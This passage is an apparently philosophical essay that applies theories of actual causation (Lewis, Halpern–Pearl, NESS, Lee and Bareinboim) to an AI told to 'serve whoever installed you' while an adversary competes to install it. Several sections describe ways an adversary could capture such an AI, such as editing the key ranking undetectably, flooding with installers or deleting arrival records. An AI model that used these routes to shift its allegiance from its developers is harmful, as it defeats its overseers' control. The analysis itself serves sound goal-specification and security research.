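In 1986 Lewis cautiously favoured a different solution. If Suzy threw her rock in exactly the same way, under the same laws, but with Billy nowhere near, the shattering would depend on her throw. The process from her hand to the broken bottle would be the same as in the actual case, and Lewis thought that whether a process is causal should depend only on the process itself and the laws. He therefore said that the actual shattering *quasi-depends* on Suzy's throw, and he allowed quasi-dependence as a link in a causal chain.

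This is appealing in the installation example. If the developers' installer does exactly what it would have done on a server that no adversary had ever touched, the adversary's presence elsewhere on the network shouldn't cancel the developers' claim. An engineer could confirm that the developers' installer starts the AI on a clean machine, but the adversary's installer would start it there too. The difference is that only the developers' process ran to its end on the real server, and no experiment elsewhere can establish that.

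Lewis later called quasi-dependence "a bad idea" and gave five reasons. One is a case in which quasi-dependence counts Billy's throw as a cause of the shattering. In this case, flying objects sometimes make small random jumps, and the two rocks are exactly alike. One series of events consists of Billy's throw, his rock's flight until just before it reaches the place where the bottle stood, the impact of Suzy's rock and the shattering. If Suzy were absent and Billy's rock made a small jump just before hitting the bottle, the resulting series would match this one in every detail, and the shattering would depend on Billy's throw. The shattering in the original series therefore quasi-depends on Billy's throw, although his rock never touched the bottle.

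Rocks do not jump, but software can do something close to it, because two installers can be identical bit for bit and computers copy files all the time. A series of events that begins with the adversary sending a file and ends with the developers' identical file starting the AI may differ very little from one in which the adversary's own file starts it. Telling the two apart requires tracking which copy went where, and comparing how the processes look will not show that.

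Another of Lewis's reasons concerns causes that work by removing an obstacle. In Ned Hall's example, a fighter pilot shoots down an enemy plane that was about to shoot down a bomber, and the bomber goes on to destroy its target. The bombing depends on what the pilot did. It would not have if the enemy plane had been about to receive an order to turn back, even though the fight itself would have been the same. Whether the pilot was a cause therefore depends on facts outside the process. There may not even be a continuous process to compare, since little happens between the shooting and the bombing except that nobody attacks the bomber. The same is true of much security work. If an engineer blocks a virus that would have deleted the developers' installer, the AI's running depends on the engineer only if the virus would otherwise have worked. We cannot use quasi-dependence to settle whether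 the engineer was a cause by examining the installer's journey to the server.

Lewis also rejected quasi-dependence because it fails when both processes run to completion and a rule decides which of them counts. In late preemption, by contrast, the losing process does not finish.

### Variables with dates

The timing can go into the model itself. Halpern and Pearl describe an analysis by Pearl in which each variable refers to a particular time, and which picks out the first throw as the cause without recording whose rock hit the bottle. For the installation example, let G₁ be 1 if the AI is running one second after noon, and G₂ be 1 if it is running two seconds after noon. The developers' installer needs one second and the adversary's needs two:

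G₁ = H  
G₂ = G₁ ∨ A

Setting H to 0 makes G₁ 0, while setting A to 0 leaves G₁ at 1. So the developers, but not the adversary, are a but-for cause of the AI's running at the first second.

The result is different for the next second. If we set H to 0, G₂ stays at 1 because the adversary's installer has arrived by then. Holding G₁ at its actual value of 1 only keeps the AI running. The 2015 version of the Halpern–Pearl definition therefore does not count H alone as a cause of G₂ = 1, and the adversary is again half of a joint cause. An AI usually has reason to ask about its origin long after it started, but with this model it must ask why it was running at the first moment it ran, not why it is running now.

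Dates also bring back some of the problems with fragile events. Whoever upgraded the network last year may be a but-for cause of the AI's running at the first second, because it would have started later with the old cables. If the adversary's installer is written to finish at the same moment as the developers', the first equation becomes G₁ = H ∨ A, and the dates no longer distinguish the two parties.

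### Holding the arrivals fixed

The 2015 definition does better with the model that includes D and B. To test the developers, we again hold B at its actual value of 0, since the adversary's installer never reached an open server. If we then set H to 0, the AI does not run, so H = 1 is a cause of G = 1. For the adversary there is again no witness, so A = 1 is not a cause. A parallel case for the adversary would require holding D at 0, which the definition does not allow because the developers' installer did reach the server. Halpern and Pass make the same point about Suzy's rock, which did hit the bottle.

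The calculation is the same as for early preemption, even though Lewis's chain breaks in only one of the two cases. It doesn't use durations, so neither network speed nor a cleverly timed installer affects the verdict. The 2001 and 2005 versions agree for the same reasons as in the early case.

The equations assume that the developers' installer arrives first. Halpern notes that a modeller can let the context determine the order instead, so the same model covers days when Suzy's rock arrives first and days when Billy's does. An AI could then know the server's rules in advance and only have to find out who arrived first. If it was the adversary, the definition identifies the adversary as the cause.

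All of this depends on including D and B in the model. Halpern and Pearl say that, in general, anyone arguing that one event rather than another was the cause needs a model with a variable whose value depends on which one it was. A modeller may have no record of the arrivals, and without them the model reduces to the single equation G = H ∨ A, in which the developers and the adversary have the same role.

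### When neither side arrives first

Sometimes G = H ∨ A describes the case completely. Suppose the server has no lock and both installers arrive at the same instant. Each is enough to start the AI, both run to completion, and neither has priority. This is true overdetermination, like the forest fire that lightning and an arsonist's match were each enough to start.

Under the 2015 definition, neither party alone is a cause. If we set H to 0, the AI still runs because A is 1, and when testing H alone we may not set A to 0, because that is not its actual value. If we set both to 0, the AI does not run, and no smaller change has this effect. The only cause is therefore the pair {H = 1, A = 1}, and Halpern calls each member *part* of a cause. Adding D and B to the model doesn't change this, because both are now 1. Under the earlier versions, each party alone is a cause, because we may suppose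 that the other sent nothing, and whether the AI runs then depends on the party being tested. The same is true under Lee and Bareinboim's definition.

The difference matters when we compare overdetermination with a case where the server needs both installers, as a safe may need two keys. In the second case, the equation is G = H ∧ A, and each installer is a but-for cause.

| How the AI comes to run | 2001 and 2005 versions | 2015 version |
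|---|---|---|
| the developers' installer arrives first | H | H |
| both installers are needed | H and A, each alone | H and A, each alone |
| either is enough and both succeed | H and A, each alone | only H and A together |

Halpern thinks the 2015 version's ability to tell the last two cases apart is arguably an advantage, though he also sees some reason to call the match and the lightning each a cause in its own right. He points out that his definition also calls each a cause if we add variables for whether the fire came from the match only, the lightning only or both. Holding the first two of these variables at 0 makes the fire depend on each of the two events. Lewis thought it could be unclear whether to call both events causes or neither, and was sure only that we cannot call one a cause and not the other. He set such cases aside as poor tests for a theory.

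An AI with the instruction "serve whoever installed you" can't leave this case undecided, because it has to do something. If only a single cause counts as an installer, the AI has no installer. If each part of a cause counts, it has two principals who want opposite things. The remaining option is to treat the developers and the adversary together as one installer. The AI might then do only what both approve, which would give the adversary a veto over everything the developers ask for. Or it might look for a compromise, which would put some of the AI's abilities to work for the adversary.

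Sharing also gives the adversary a reason to act more than once. If the adversary sends 99 installers and all of them succeed alongside the developers' one, the joint cause has a hundred parts. An AI that weighted the parts equally would give the adversary 99 percent of the weight. Counting people instead of installers would help only if the AI could tell that one adversary sent all 99.

The developers can prevent ties by making the server accept only one installer, but this protects them only if the order of arrival remains known. In *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality*, Dyrkolbotn (2017) defends a "principle of presumption", which lets us regard a possible cause as preempted only if we have independent evidence that it was, and argues that the two main definitions in the Halpern–Pearl tradition violate it. The principle is sensible for assigning blame, since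 a person who lit a fire should not escape responsibility just because somebody else might have lit it first, but it works badly for deciding who controls an AI. An adversary who lost the race could delete the record of who arrived first, and an AI that followed the principle would then have to treat the adversary as an equal part of its cause. When the order of arrival is unknown, it would be safer for the AI to serve neither party until someone establishes the order.

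## Trumping: two complete attempts and a rule of priority

In late preemption, the adversary's installer reaches a locked server, so one step of the adversary's attempt never happens. The Halpern–Pearl definition identifies the developers as the cause by holding fixed the absence of that step. But a server could let both installers finish and then apply a rule about which one counts. *Trumping Preemption* (2000), by the philosopher Jonathan Schaffer, describes cases with this structure.

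In Schaffer's main example, it is a law of magic that the first spell cast on any day takes effect at midnight. Merlin casts a spell at noon to turn a prince into a frog. Morgana casts the same spell at six, nobody casts any others, and at midnight the prince becomes a frog. Schaffer holds that Merlin's spell caused this and Morgana's did not, because the law gives effect only to the first spell. Yet nothing went wrong with Morgana's spell, and without Merlin's it would have turned the prince into a frog at the same moment. In a second example, from Bas van Fraassen, a major and a sergeant both shout "Charge!" at a corporal, who charges. Since a corporal must obey the higher rank when orders conflict, it seems that the major's order caused the charge and the sergeant's did not.

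These cases led Lewis to give up his long-held assumption that a preempted cause always fails because something cuts its process short. The repairs based on that assumption fail here. Making the test consider when the effect happens doesn't help, because the prince changes at midnight with or without Merlin. Quasi-dependence wrongly counts Morgana's spell as a cause, because the spell and its result match what would have happened on a day when hers was the only spell. Lewis admitted that the soldiers might be an ordinary case, if hearing the major blocks the sergeant's signal somewhere in a soldier's brain. But nobody knows whether it does, and he thought a theory of causation should also cover the possibility that it doesn't.

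### Two signatures on one server

Suppose the server accepts signed instructions until noon and then starts the AI with the instruction that has the highest-ranking signature. The developers sign with the top-ranking key, and the adversary signs with a lower-ranking key stolen from a contractor. Both submit "serve whoever installed you". At noon the server holds two complete files, each with a valid signature, and starts the AI.

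With on/off variables, the equation is G = H ∨ A, the same as when two installers arrive at the same instant, and again only the pair counts as a cause under the 2015 Halpern–Pearl definition. This model leaves out the ranking. *Actual causation and the art of modeling* (2011) explains why, using the case of the soldiers. If the only order anyone can give is the order to march, two orders can never conflict, so the model cannot represent whose order would win a conflict.

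The remedy is to give each variable more values. Let H and A be 0 for no instruction, 1 for "serve whoever installed you" and 2 for some other instruction, such as "make paperclips". G is 0 if the AI does not run, and otherwise it is the number of the instruction that the AI runs with. The ranking then becomes an equation:

G = H if H ≠ 0, and otherwise G = A

| Set by hand | H | A | G |
|---|---|---|---|
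| nothing | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| H = 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| H = 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| A = 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A = 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| H = 0 and A = 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Changing H from 1 to 2 changes G from 1 to 2, so H = 1 is a but-for cause of G = 1. While H is 1, changing A makes no difference, so A = 1 is not a cause. AC3 excludes the pair H = 1 and A = 1 because H = 1 is enough by itself. In *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* (2021), the major can order a charge, order a halt or stay silent, and the verdict is also that the sergeant did not cause the charge.

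The adversary still counts as a cause under the 2001 and 2005 versions of the definition, because they let us suppose that the developers signed nothing, and in that case whether the AI runs depends on A. Halpern and Pearl did not mind the corresponding result for the soldiers. In the model they considered most obvious, both orders cause the advance, and they did not fully share Schaffer's and Lewis's intuitions. For an AI choosing whom to serve, the 2015 version is safer.

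### This goal rather than another

Even under the 2015 version, whether the developers alone are the cause depends on which outcome we choose. They alone are the cause of the AI's running *with instruction 1*. If the outcome is that the AI runs at all, no change to H alone prevents it, because the server would use the adversary's file if the developers had submitted nothing. Only setting both H and A to 0 keeps the AI from running, so H and A together are the cause.

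Schaffer and Hitchcock have both argued that causal claims are contrastive. On this view, "the developers caused the AI to run" is incomplete until we state the alternatives. A complete claim has the form "one event *rather than another* caused one outcome *rather than another*." In the installation model, the developers' signing instruction 1 rather than 2 caused the AI to run with instruction 1 rather than 2, but their signing instruction 1 rather than nothing did not cause the AI to run rather than not run. Every such claim about the adversary's instruction is false.

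Hitchcock applied this approach to Schaffer's cases in *Trumping and contrastive causation* (2011). He found the cases much more complex than they first appear and concluded that there is little reason to count trumping as a kind of preemption. The installation model gives his conclusion some support. The developers and the adversary are in the same position as two parties whose installers arrive together when the question is whether the AI runs at all, and they differ only when the question is which instruction it runs with.

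An AI trying to interpret its goal should ask why it has this goal rather than another. However, the word "installed" suggests asking who got it running, which has a different answer here. Developers who rely on a causal test would have to specify the contrast as well as the test.

### Causation as influence

Lewis's theory of influence builds on the same observation. He called a slightly different version of an event, or a similar event in its place, an *alteration* of that event. One event *influences* another if a substantial range of not-too-distant alterations of the first would have led to alterations of the second, at least some of which differ from each other. An event causes another if a chain of influence leads from the first to the second.

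If the major had shouted "Retreat!" or "Take cover!", the soldiers would have retreated or taken cover. If the sergeant had shouted either one and the major's order had stayed the same, they would still have advanced. So the major's order influences what the soldiers do, while the sergeant's has little or no influence.

Lewis kept the chains because the start of a process can fail to influence its end. In a case he takes from Harry Frankfurt, a neuroscientist wants Jones to behave in a certain way. She reads his brain, predicts that he will do so by himself and leaves him alone, but would have taken control otherwise. No change in Jones's initial brain state would have altered his behaviour, although that state plainly caused the behaviour. An adversary could do the same to the developers by watching what they sign and replacing anything other than instruction 1. If they sign instruction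 1 of their own accord, the adversary does nothing, but changing H no longer changes G.

Lewis would find a chain through the moment when the server holds the developers' instruction and the adversary has decided not to interfere. The 2015 Halpern–Pearl definition also identifies the developers if the model has a variable for the adversary's interference, which we can hold at its actual value of 0. *Frankfurt style counterexamples to influence theory of causation* (Jovanovic 2025) uses cases of this kind against Lewis's treatment.

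Almost everything slightly influences an event, so Lewis counted only comparatively large influences as causes. But this comparison can favour the wrong person. In *Causation, influence, and effluence*, Schaffer (2001) imagines Pam in a room with a single button, Bob in another room with a huge switchboard, and Vic strapped to a chair and covered with electrodes. Pam presses her button, Bob just watches, and Vic is electrocuted. Pam obviously did it, but she could hardly have done it differently, whereas Bob could have changed the shock in countless ways. By Lewis's measure, Bob's watching influenced what happened to Vic far more than Pam's pressing did.

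A defender of Lewis might say that working the switchboard is too distant an alteration of merely watching. Schaffer answers that motion detectors could replace the switches, so Bob would only need to stick out his tongue. This reply seems hard to resist.

An administrator who has full access to the server but only watches the installation is in Bob's position, and on Lewis's theory could be more of a cause than the developers.

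Schaffer then changes the case so that Pam has no influence at all. Her button is now magic, and she presses it at noon. At six, Bob sets a magic switchboard to produce the same shock. By a law of magic, the first spell of the day takes effect at midnight. Pam's button can cast only one spell, and if she had not pressed it, Bob's spell would have produced the same shock at midnight. Changing what she did would not have changed the shock, but her spell was still the one that took effect under the law. Lewis's theory gave the right answer about Merlin only because Merlin could have cast other spells.

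This objection also applies to the three-valued model. Suppose the developers' key can sign only one approved instruction, so that H can be 0 or 1 but not 2. The table then loses the line that made H = 1 a cause, and under the 2015 definition only the pair is a cause again, although the ranking has not changed. Limiting what a powerful key can sign is a sensible security measure, but here it would mean the developers were no longer the sole cause.

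### Modelling how the rule works

Halpern and Pearl's own way of capturing trumping does not have this weakness. They add a variable for whether the lower-ranking order takes effect. In the installation example, let E be the adversary's effective instruction:

E = A if H = 0, and otherwise E = 0  
G = H if H ≠ 0, and otherwise G = E

The actual value of E is 0 because the developers submitted an instruction. If we hold E at 0 and set H to 0, the AI does not run. So H = 1 is a cause of the AI's running with instruction 1, and of its running at all, even if the developers' key can sign nothing else. The adversary is not a cause of either. Halpern and Pearl treat Merlin and Morgana the same way, with a variable for whether each spell is effective.

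The drawback is that E puts an interruption back into the story. According to Halpern and Pearl, Schaffer seems to want to rule out such a model, or at least to let trumping work in other ways. They answer that discussing trumping in their framework requires specifying how it works, and that different mechanisms can give different causes. For example, a corporal might first check whether the two orders conflict and, if they don't, listen only to the sergeant, whose accent is clearer. Halpern and Pearl think it would then make perfect sense to call the sergeant the cause.

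Software can easily work like this corporal. A server might compare the two files, use the developers' if they differ, and otherwise use the adversary's because it is already in memory. This server gives the same output as the original for every combination of instructions, but the AI now runs from the adversary's copy. The developers remain a but-for cause of G = 1, since if they had given a different instruction, the files would have differed and the server would have used theirs. If the model includes a variable for whether the files conflict, the adversary becomes a cause too, because we can hold that variable at "no conflict" while changing A. An AI that knew only which inputs lead to which outputs could not tell the two servers apart.

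### Whether trumping is a separate kind of case

Bernstein argues in *A Closer Look at Trumping* that a full description of the mechanism always shows trumping to be a more familiar kind of case. Her example is a safe that locks at midnight in response to the first command of the day. It receives one command at six in the morning and an identical one at noon. If the safe's circuits select the first command as soon as it arrives, they disable the second long before midnight, and the case is early preemption. If the circuits wait until midnight and then compare the times, the process started by each command runs to completion. Each command was enough to lock the safe, so Bernstein concludes that the case is a form of overdetermination. She reports that Hitchcock, and L. A. Paul and Ned Hall, also class trumping as overdetermination.

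Her main argument is that nothing about the two processes themselves distinguishes them in the second version. If the comparison of times failed, they would be an ordinary tie. She also finds it implausible that a law of nature would give one process priority only after both had finished. Schaffer's side can answer that the law is part of what makes something a cause, and that only Merlin's spell meets the law's condition of being first.

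Bernstein's doubt about laws that wait has little force for computers, though it may be fair in the Merlin case. She herself describes an enrolment system that collects requests for the last place in a course and checks at midnight which came first. The rule in such a system is a program that reads both requests and passes one on. At that level of detail, the losing request stops partway through the process, so ordinary preemption describes most servers better than trumping does.

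Bernstein treats the two parties unequally even when the decision comes late. She calls the losing command an "asymmetric overdeterminer", a peculiar sort of cause that completes its process but has its contribution blocked by the mechanism. This classification might suit a theory that sorts causes into kinds. But if an AI is told to serve its installer, it would give the adversary a partial claim merely for submitting a valid file that the server never used.

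### What control of the rule is worth

An adversary who can edit the ranking doesn't need to delay or block the developers' installer. If the adversary's key ranks first, the equation becomes G = A if A ≠ 0, and otherwise G = H. Under the 2015 definition, A = 1 is then the only cause, and the AI serves the adversary. Yet the developers would find their file on the server with a valid signature, and the AI running at noon with exactly the words they chose. An investigator would find no idle program or locked-out installer. Dyrkolbotn would require independent evidence before treating either party as preempted, and here the main evidence is the ranking.

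The adversary could even edit the ranking after noon. Both parties submitted the same instruction, so the AI would have started in the same way under either ranking, and the change can't be detected from its behaviour. An AI that read the edited file would have the right values for H and A but the wrong equation for G.

Adding the ranking as a variable lets the model represent the edit but gives a less useful verdict. Let R record whose key ranks first. Changing R alone leaves G at 1, so the edit by itself is not a cause of the AI's running with instruction 1. But changing both R and the lower-ranking party's instruction does change G, so the two are a joint cause. After the edit, the developers therefore count as part of a cause again, and on an honest server, so does the adversary.

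The developers can check the ranking before launch by submitting two different instructions on a copy of the server and seeing which one the AI uses. That would reveal a reversed ranking, though not a server that favours the adversary only when the files are identical. They could also avoid identical files by having each installer name the key it was signed with, as in "serve the holder of this key". An adversary who controlled the ranking could still win, but the AI's instruction would name the adversary's key, so the developers could see that they had lost.

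## Switches: telling the author of a goal from someone who only routed it

Other people may handle an instruction before it reaches the AI. Suppose the developers write "serve whoever installed you" and give the file to a delivery company that has two servers, either of which can install it. An operator at the company picks the first server. If the operator had picked the second, the AI would have run with the same instruction at the same moment. A good test should not count the operator as a cause of the AI's goal, because the operator only decided how the instruction arrived.

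Philosophers call such a choice a switch, after a story by Ned Hall in which an engineer sends a train down one of two tracks that rejoin before the station. Most people judge that the engineer did not cause the train to arrive. In the installation example, let S be 1 if the operator picks the first server and 0 if the operator picks the second. P₁ and P₂ stand for each server installing the AI:

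P₁ = S  
P₂ = ¬S  
G = P₁ ∨ P₂

| Set by hand | S | P₁ | P₂ | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| S = 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| S = 0 and P₂ = 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The but-for test correctly excludes the operator's choice as a cause, since the AI runs whichever server the operator picks. The 2015 Halpern–Pearl definition wrongly counts S = 1 as a cause of G = 1, because it lets us hold P₂ at its actual value of 0 while we set S to 0, and then the AI does not run (last line). Holding a variable at its actual value is also how the definition picked out the developers as a cause when an adversary's backup was waiting.

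Adding the developers to the model does not remove the operator from the list of causes. If H is 1 when the developers hand over the file, the first two equations become P₁ = H ∧ S and P₂ = H ∧ ¬S. The developers are then a but-for cause, and the operator is still a cause for the same reason as before. The word "installed" is little help, because the company's server did put the AI on its machine. An adversary could get onto the list of causes just by offering the developers a fast download site.

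Halpern and Pearl, whom Beckers and Vennekens (2018) quote in *A Principled Approach to Defining Actual Causation*, defend this verdict by saying that causal models "earn their value in abnormal circumstances", such as a track that might break down. Dyrkolbotn also doubts that the definition gets the switch wrong. The second server might have been out of order, and then the operator's choice would have mattered. But if the server was working, that possibility is at most a reason to think well of the operator, and hardly a reason for an AI to obey them.

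Dyrkolbotn notes that the definition counts a switch as a cause whichever way it is set. Dropping anyone who would have been a cause either way would therefore exclude switches, but it would also exclude the developers in early preemption. In that model, the adversary's installer follows B = A ∧ ¬H. With the adversary's program in place, this reduces to B = ¬H, the same form as P₂ = ¬S. If the developers send nothing, the adversary's installer starts the AI. The 2015 definition then counts the developers' inaction as a cause, because the AI does not run if we set H to 1 while holding D at 0. So the developers are a cause whether they act or not, just like the operator.

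### Dependence and production

Some philosophers think the trouble comes from using "cause" for two relations, which Hall calls dependence and production in *Two Concepts of Causation*. Dependence is the but-for relation. Production is harder to define, but it is what we mean when we say that one event generated another or brought it about. Suzy's throw produces the shattering of the bottle, although the shattering does not depend on it. Conversely, the bombing depends on the fighter pilot who protects the bomber, but he does nothing to produce it.

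Hall argues that people hold several beliefs about causation that cannot all be true of one relation. They believe that causation is transitive, that an unbroken chain in space and time connects causes to their effects, and that whether a process is causal depends only on the process itself and the laws. They also believe that but-for dependence is enough for causation and that a failure to act can be a cause. Cases like the fighter pilot show that these last two beliefs conflict with the first three. Hall thinks the first three are true of production and assigns the last two to dependence.

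Whether dependence or production matters depends on the purpose. Hall imagines a weak player who only wants the team to win. The team is certain to win if this player sits out and will probably lose otherwise. The player can help produce a victory only by playing, but the sensible choice is to sit out, because decisions should follow dependence. But for an electron now to be the same electron as one a moment ago, the earlier stage must have produced the later one. The question "who installed you?" seems closer to the electron case, where production matters. If an engineer stops a virus from deleting the installer, the AI's running depends on that engineer, but nobody would say that the engineer installed the AI.

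However, Hall concludes that what counts as a producer depends on the level of description. He describes a component that fires only when it receives two signals, so both seem to produce its firing. Inside the component, though, one signal only switches off something that would have blocked the other. Many computer systems work this way. If a server quarantines every file until the developers approve it, their approval only removes an obstacle, and an AI that looked closely at the permissions system could conclude that the developers had produced nothing. Beckers and Vennekens avoid this problem by allowing a chain of production to include events that fail to happen.

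Researchers also disagree about whether a switch produces anything. Lee and Bareinboim say it does not, because it only selects a route. Beckers and Vennekens hold that flipping the switch produces the train's arrival, and that not flipping it would have produced it too. On their view, an AI that served all its producers would still serve the operator, so a definition needs another condition to exclude the operator.

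### Necessary elements of sufficient sets

Beckers and Vennekens's idea of production turns out to match a test from law. The legal scholar Richard Wright proposed it because the but-for test fails when there is more than one sufficient cause. Under Wright's NESS test, a cause is a *necessary element of a sufficient set*. That is, it belongs to some set of actual conditions that was enough for the outcome, and the set would not have been enough without it. Beckers (2020), in *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation*, states the test for causal models. X = x is a direct NESS cause of Y = y if there are other variables W, with actual values w, such that:

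- X = x and W = w both actually hold.
- Together they are enough, by the equation for Y, to make Y = y whatever values the remaining variables have.
- W = w is not enough without X = x.

A NESS cause is one that a chain of direct NESS causes connects to the outcome.

In early preemption, H = 1 is enough for D = 1, and D = 1 is enough for G = 1 whatever the value of B, so the developers are a NESS cause. The adversary is not, because the waiting program is not part of such a chain. The verdicts are the same, by the same steps, in late preemption, where the server is already locked when the adversary's installer reaches it. But in the switch case, S = 1 is enough for P₁ = 1, which is enough for G = 1, so the operator is also a NESS cause.

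Oddly, the test also counts the developers as a cause of the adversary's success when they do nothing. Suppose that in the race between the two installers the developers never send theirs (H = 0), so it doesn't reach the server (D = 0). Its absence and the adversary's sending an installer are together enough for the adversary's installer to get in and start the AI. Beckers calls it unacceptable to conclude, in the corresponding case, that Suzy's not throwing helped cause Billy's rock to break the bottle.

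Beckers and Vennekens deal with such results by adding a principle of asymmetry, which says that if an event caused an outcome, its absence would not have caused the same outcome. In its simplest form, their definition requires that X = x be a NESS cause of Y = y and that, for some other value x′, X = x′ would not have been one. The operator fails this test because S = 0 would also have caused the AI to run, through the second server. But in early preemption the developers fail it too, because H = 0 would also have caused the AI to run, through the adversary's installer. An AI using this definition would again identify no installer whenever a backup was waiting.

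Beckers and Vennekens accept that early preemption and switches have the same structure. They think people judge the two differently because the backups are not equally reliable. A boy who would have thrown a rock might have missed, but railway tracks rarely break. They therefore allow a model to leave open whether the backup would have worked, and they count an event as a cause if, on at least one answer to that question, its absence would not have caused the outcome. In an example by McDermott that supports them, a fielder catches a ball that was heading for a brick wall with a window behind it, and few people say that the catch saved the window. Hall reports that judgements tend to reverse if a second fielder replaces the wall.

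This may well be how people judge catches, but it would let an adversary keep the developers from counting as a cause of the AI's running by making the waiting program more reliable. The developers are a cause if the program has a bug that might have stopped it from working, but not if it is certain to work, even though the program does nothing in either case.

To handle late preemption, Beckers and Vennekens add times to the events in a model, so that a process that finishes after the outcome does not count as producing it. Billy's rock arrives after the bottle has shattered, so Suzy is the only cause. They object to the usual equation, in which Suzy's hit prevents Billy's, because her rock is not part of the mechanism that carries his. The objection is reasonable for rocks, but a server's lock is part of the mechanism that keeps a second installer out. If the model includes the lock, as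 in B = A ∧ ¬D, then H = 0 would have produced the AI's running by leaving the server open to the adversary. The developers therefore still fail the asymmetry condition, even with times added.

Beckers's *counterfactual NESS* definition uses a weaker condition based on paths. X = x must be a NESS cause of the outcome along some path, and X must have an alternative value that would not have been a NESS cause along that path or any part of it. In early preemption, the developers' act leads to G through D, while their inaction would have led to G through B, so the developers count as a cause. They also count in late preemption, where their inaction would have led to G through D and then B. But Lee and Bareinboim point out a problem: the operator's two choices also lead to G through different servers, so the operator counts as a cause too.

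### Productive actual causation

Lee and Bareinboim's own definition, productive actual causation, is meant to exclude switches without losing preempting causes. To test whether X = x caused Y = y, we look for an alternative value x′ and a witness, which is a set of variables W with values w′ (W may be empty). They must meet three conditions:

- **C1, dependence.** Setting X to x′ and W to w′ changes the outcome. W may include only variables that would keep their actual values if we set X to x′ alone, though w′ need not be those actual values. No smaller part of the combined change may be enough to change the outcome, whatever values we choose for the variables in W.
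- **C2, production.** A path leads from X to Y through variables outside W. Each variable along the way changes its value under the combined change and is itself a cause of Y = y by this same definition, with the same witness.
- **C3, asymmetry.** In the model where X is set to x′, X = x′ does not meet C1 and C2 for the same outcome.

The operator fails C1 because setting S to 0 changes both P₁ and P₂, so neither can be in the witness, and changing S alone does not stop the AI. The restriction on witnesses also fixes a problem in the Halpern–Pearl definition, which would count an adversary as a cause if one of its actions both triggered a threat to the AI and blocked it. Lee and Bareinboim's definition excludes such an action because the threat would disappear along with it, so we cannot hold the threat fixed. The definition excludes the boulder as a cause of the hiker's survival for the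 same reason.

Their worked example of preemption, the story of Suzy and Billy, has the same equations as the race between the two installers. The developers are a cause with the witness A = 0, which is allowed because whether the adversary sends an installer does not depend on H. C1 holds because the AI does not run if neither party sends an installer, and removing only one party is not enough to stop it. C2 holds along the path through D, which changes from 1 to 0. D = 1 is itself a cause with the same witness, because if the developers' installer fails to arrive, the AI runs only if the adversary has sent one. C3 holds because, starting from a world where the developers send nothing, sending an installer could never stop the AI.

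To test the adversary, we can set A to 0 with the witness D = 0. The AI then does not run, and neither change alone would stop it, so C1 holds. But the only path from A to G goes through B, which is 0 both before and after the changes, so C2 fails and the adversary is not a cause.

C3 matters more in a slightly more realistic switch. Suppose each server may or may not be working, which Z₁ and Z₂ record, and both are in fact working:

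G = (S ∧ Z₁) ∨ (¬S ∧ Z₂)

If we suppose the second server is down, whether the AI runs depends on the operator choosing the first, so S = 1 meets C1 and C2. But if the operator had chosen the second server, we could have supposed the first was down, and S = 0 would have met the same conditions. C3 therefore excludes the operator.

Lee and Bareinboim compare the definitions on a switch, on preemption and on a tie in which two causes are each sufficient. They judge their own definition correct on all three. In their comparison, the Halpern–Pearl versions, counterfactual NESS and a more recent definition by Beckers for models that involve chance fail only on the switch. Beckers and Vennekens's definition fails only on preemption, but that judgment is a little harsh because Lee and Bareinboim tested the simpler version, without times or uncertain backups. Their preemption test also covers only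 late preemption.

### The early case under the same definition

The early case is harder for productive actual causation. Its equations are D = H, B = A ∧ ¬H and G = D ∨ B, and H and A are both 1. The witness A = 0 again satisfies C1 for the developers, because the AI stops only if we remove both their act and the adversary's program. C2 then requires D = 1 to be a cause with the same witness. But setting D to 0 alone stops the AI, because the developers have still sent their installer, so the adversary's program stays idle. Setting A to 0 as well is unnecessary, so D fails the last part of C1 with this witness. The path through B also fails, because B does not change. No other witness works, so the definition as written does not count the developers as a cause.

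It does not count the adversary as a cause either. But D = 1 is a cause if we test it separately with an empty witness, so an AI that applied the definition literally would conclude that an installer had started it but that nobody who sent the installer was a cause.

The obvious repair is to let each variable on the path have its own witness. D = 1 then passes with an empty witness, so the developers count as a cause, while the operator and the adversary are still excluded. Lee and Bareinboim seem to intend this, because they do it in another example, where a captain orders two riflemen to fire and either shot would have killed the prisoner. They test the captain with an empty witness but test one rifleman while supposing that the other did not fire. If both tests had to share a witness, the captain would not count as a cause, although the prisoner would have lived without the order.

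| Definition | Operator in a switch | Developers, late preemption | Developers, early preemption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halpern–Pearl (2015) | cause | cause | cause |
| NESS | cause | cause | cause |
| Beckers–Vennekens, simplest form | not a cause | not a cause | not a cause |
| Counterfactual NESS | cause | cause | cause |
| Productive, shared witness | not a cause | cause | not a cause |
| Productive, separate witnesses | not a cause | cause | cause |

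Only the last line has the right verdict in every column, and even that depends on what the early model leaves out. In that model, we can suppose that the adversary's backup is missing, but not that the developers' installer is faulty. To add this possibility, let Z be 1 if their installer works and 0 if it doesn't, so that D = H ∧ Z. If the developers had sent nothing, the AI would have run from the adversary's installer. In that world, if the developers' installer were faulty, the AI's running would depend on their sending nothing, because sending it would stop the adversary's program without starting the AI. Their inaction would have met C1 and C2, so C3 excludes their action. Adding Z makes no difference in the late case, because a faulty installer never locks the server.

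An adversary could exploit this by choosing what triggers the backup. The developers remain a cause if the backup is set to act when their installer fails, but they may not be one if it is set to act when they send no installer, even though the backup does nothing in either case.

Lee and Bareinboim describe early preemption as structurally a switch. In their model, the backup's readiness is a background condition, so there is nothing to put in the witness and the definition does not count the first thrower as a cause. They offer two ways to change this result. One is to let the outcome record whose process succeeded, as they do for files on a server. The other borrows a legal doctrine on which a voluntary act by another person breaks the chain of causation. The modeller marks the backup's decision as voluntary and holds it at its actual value. This could work if the adversary watches the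 server in person and decides whether to act, but a program that checks a condition at midnight makes no voluntary decision. An adversary who wanted to cancel the developers' claim would therefore use a program.

### Structure or deviance

Holger Andreas and Mario Günther have made the longest series of attempts to separate switches from early preemption, with seven definitions in seven papers. They present these as three rival kinds of theory. In a *counterfactual* theory, we check whether the outcome would still have occurred if the candidate cause had not. In a *factual* theory, we start by leaving open whether either occurred, then add the candidate and check whether the outcome follows. In a *regularity* theory, we check whether the candidate belongs to a smallest set of actual conditions that, given the laws, was enough for the outcome.

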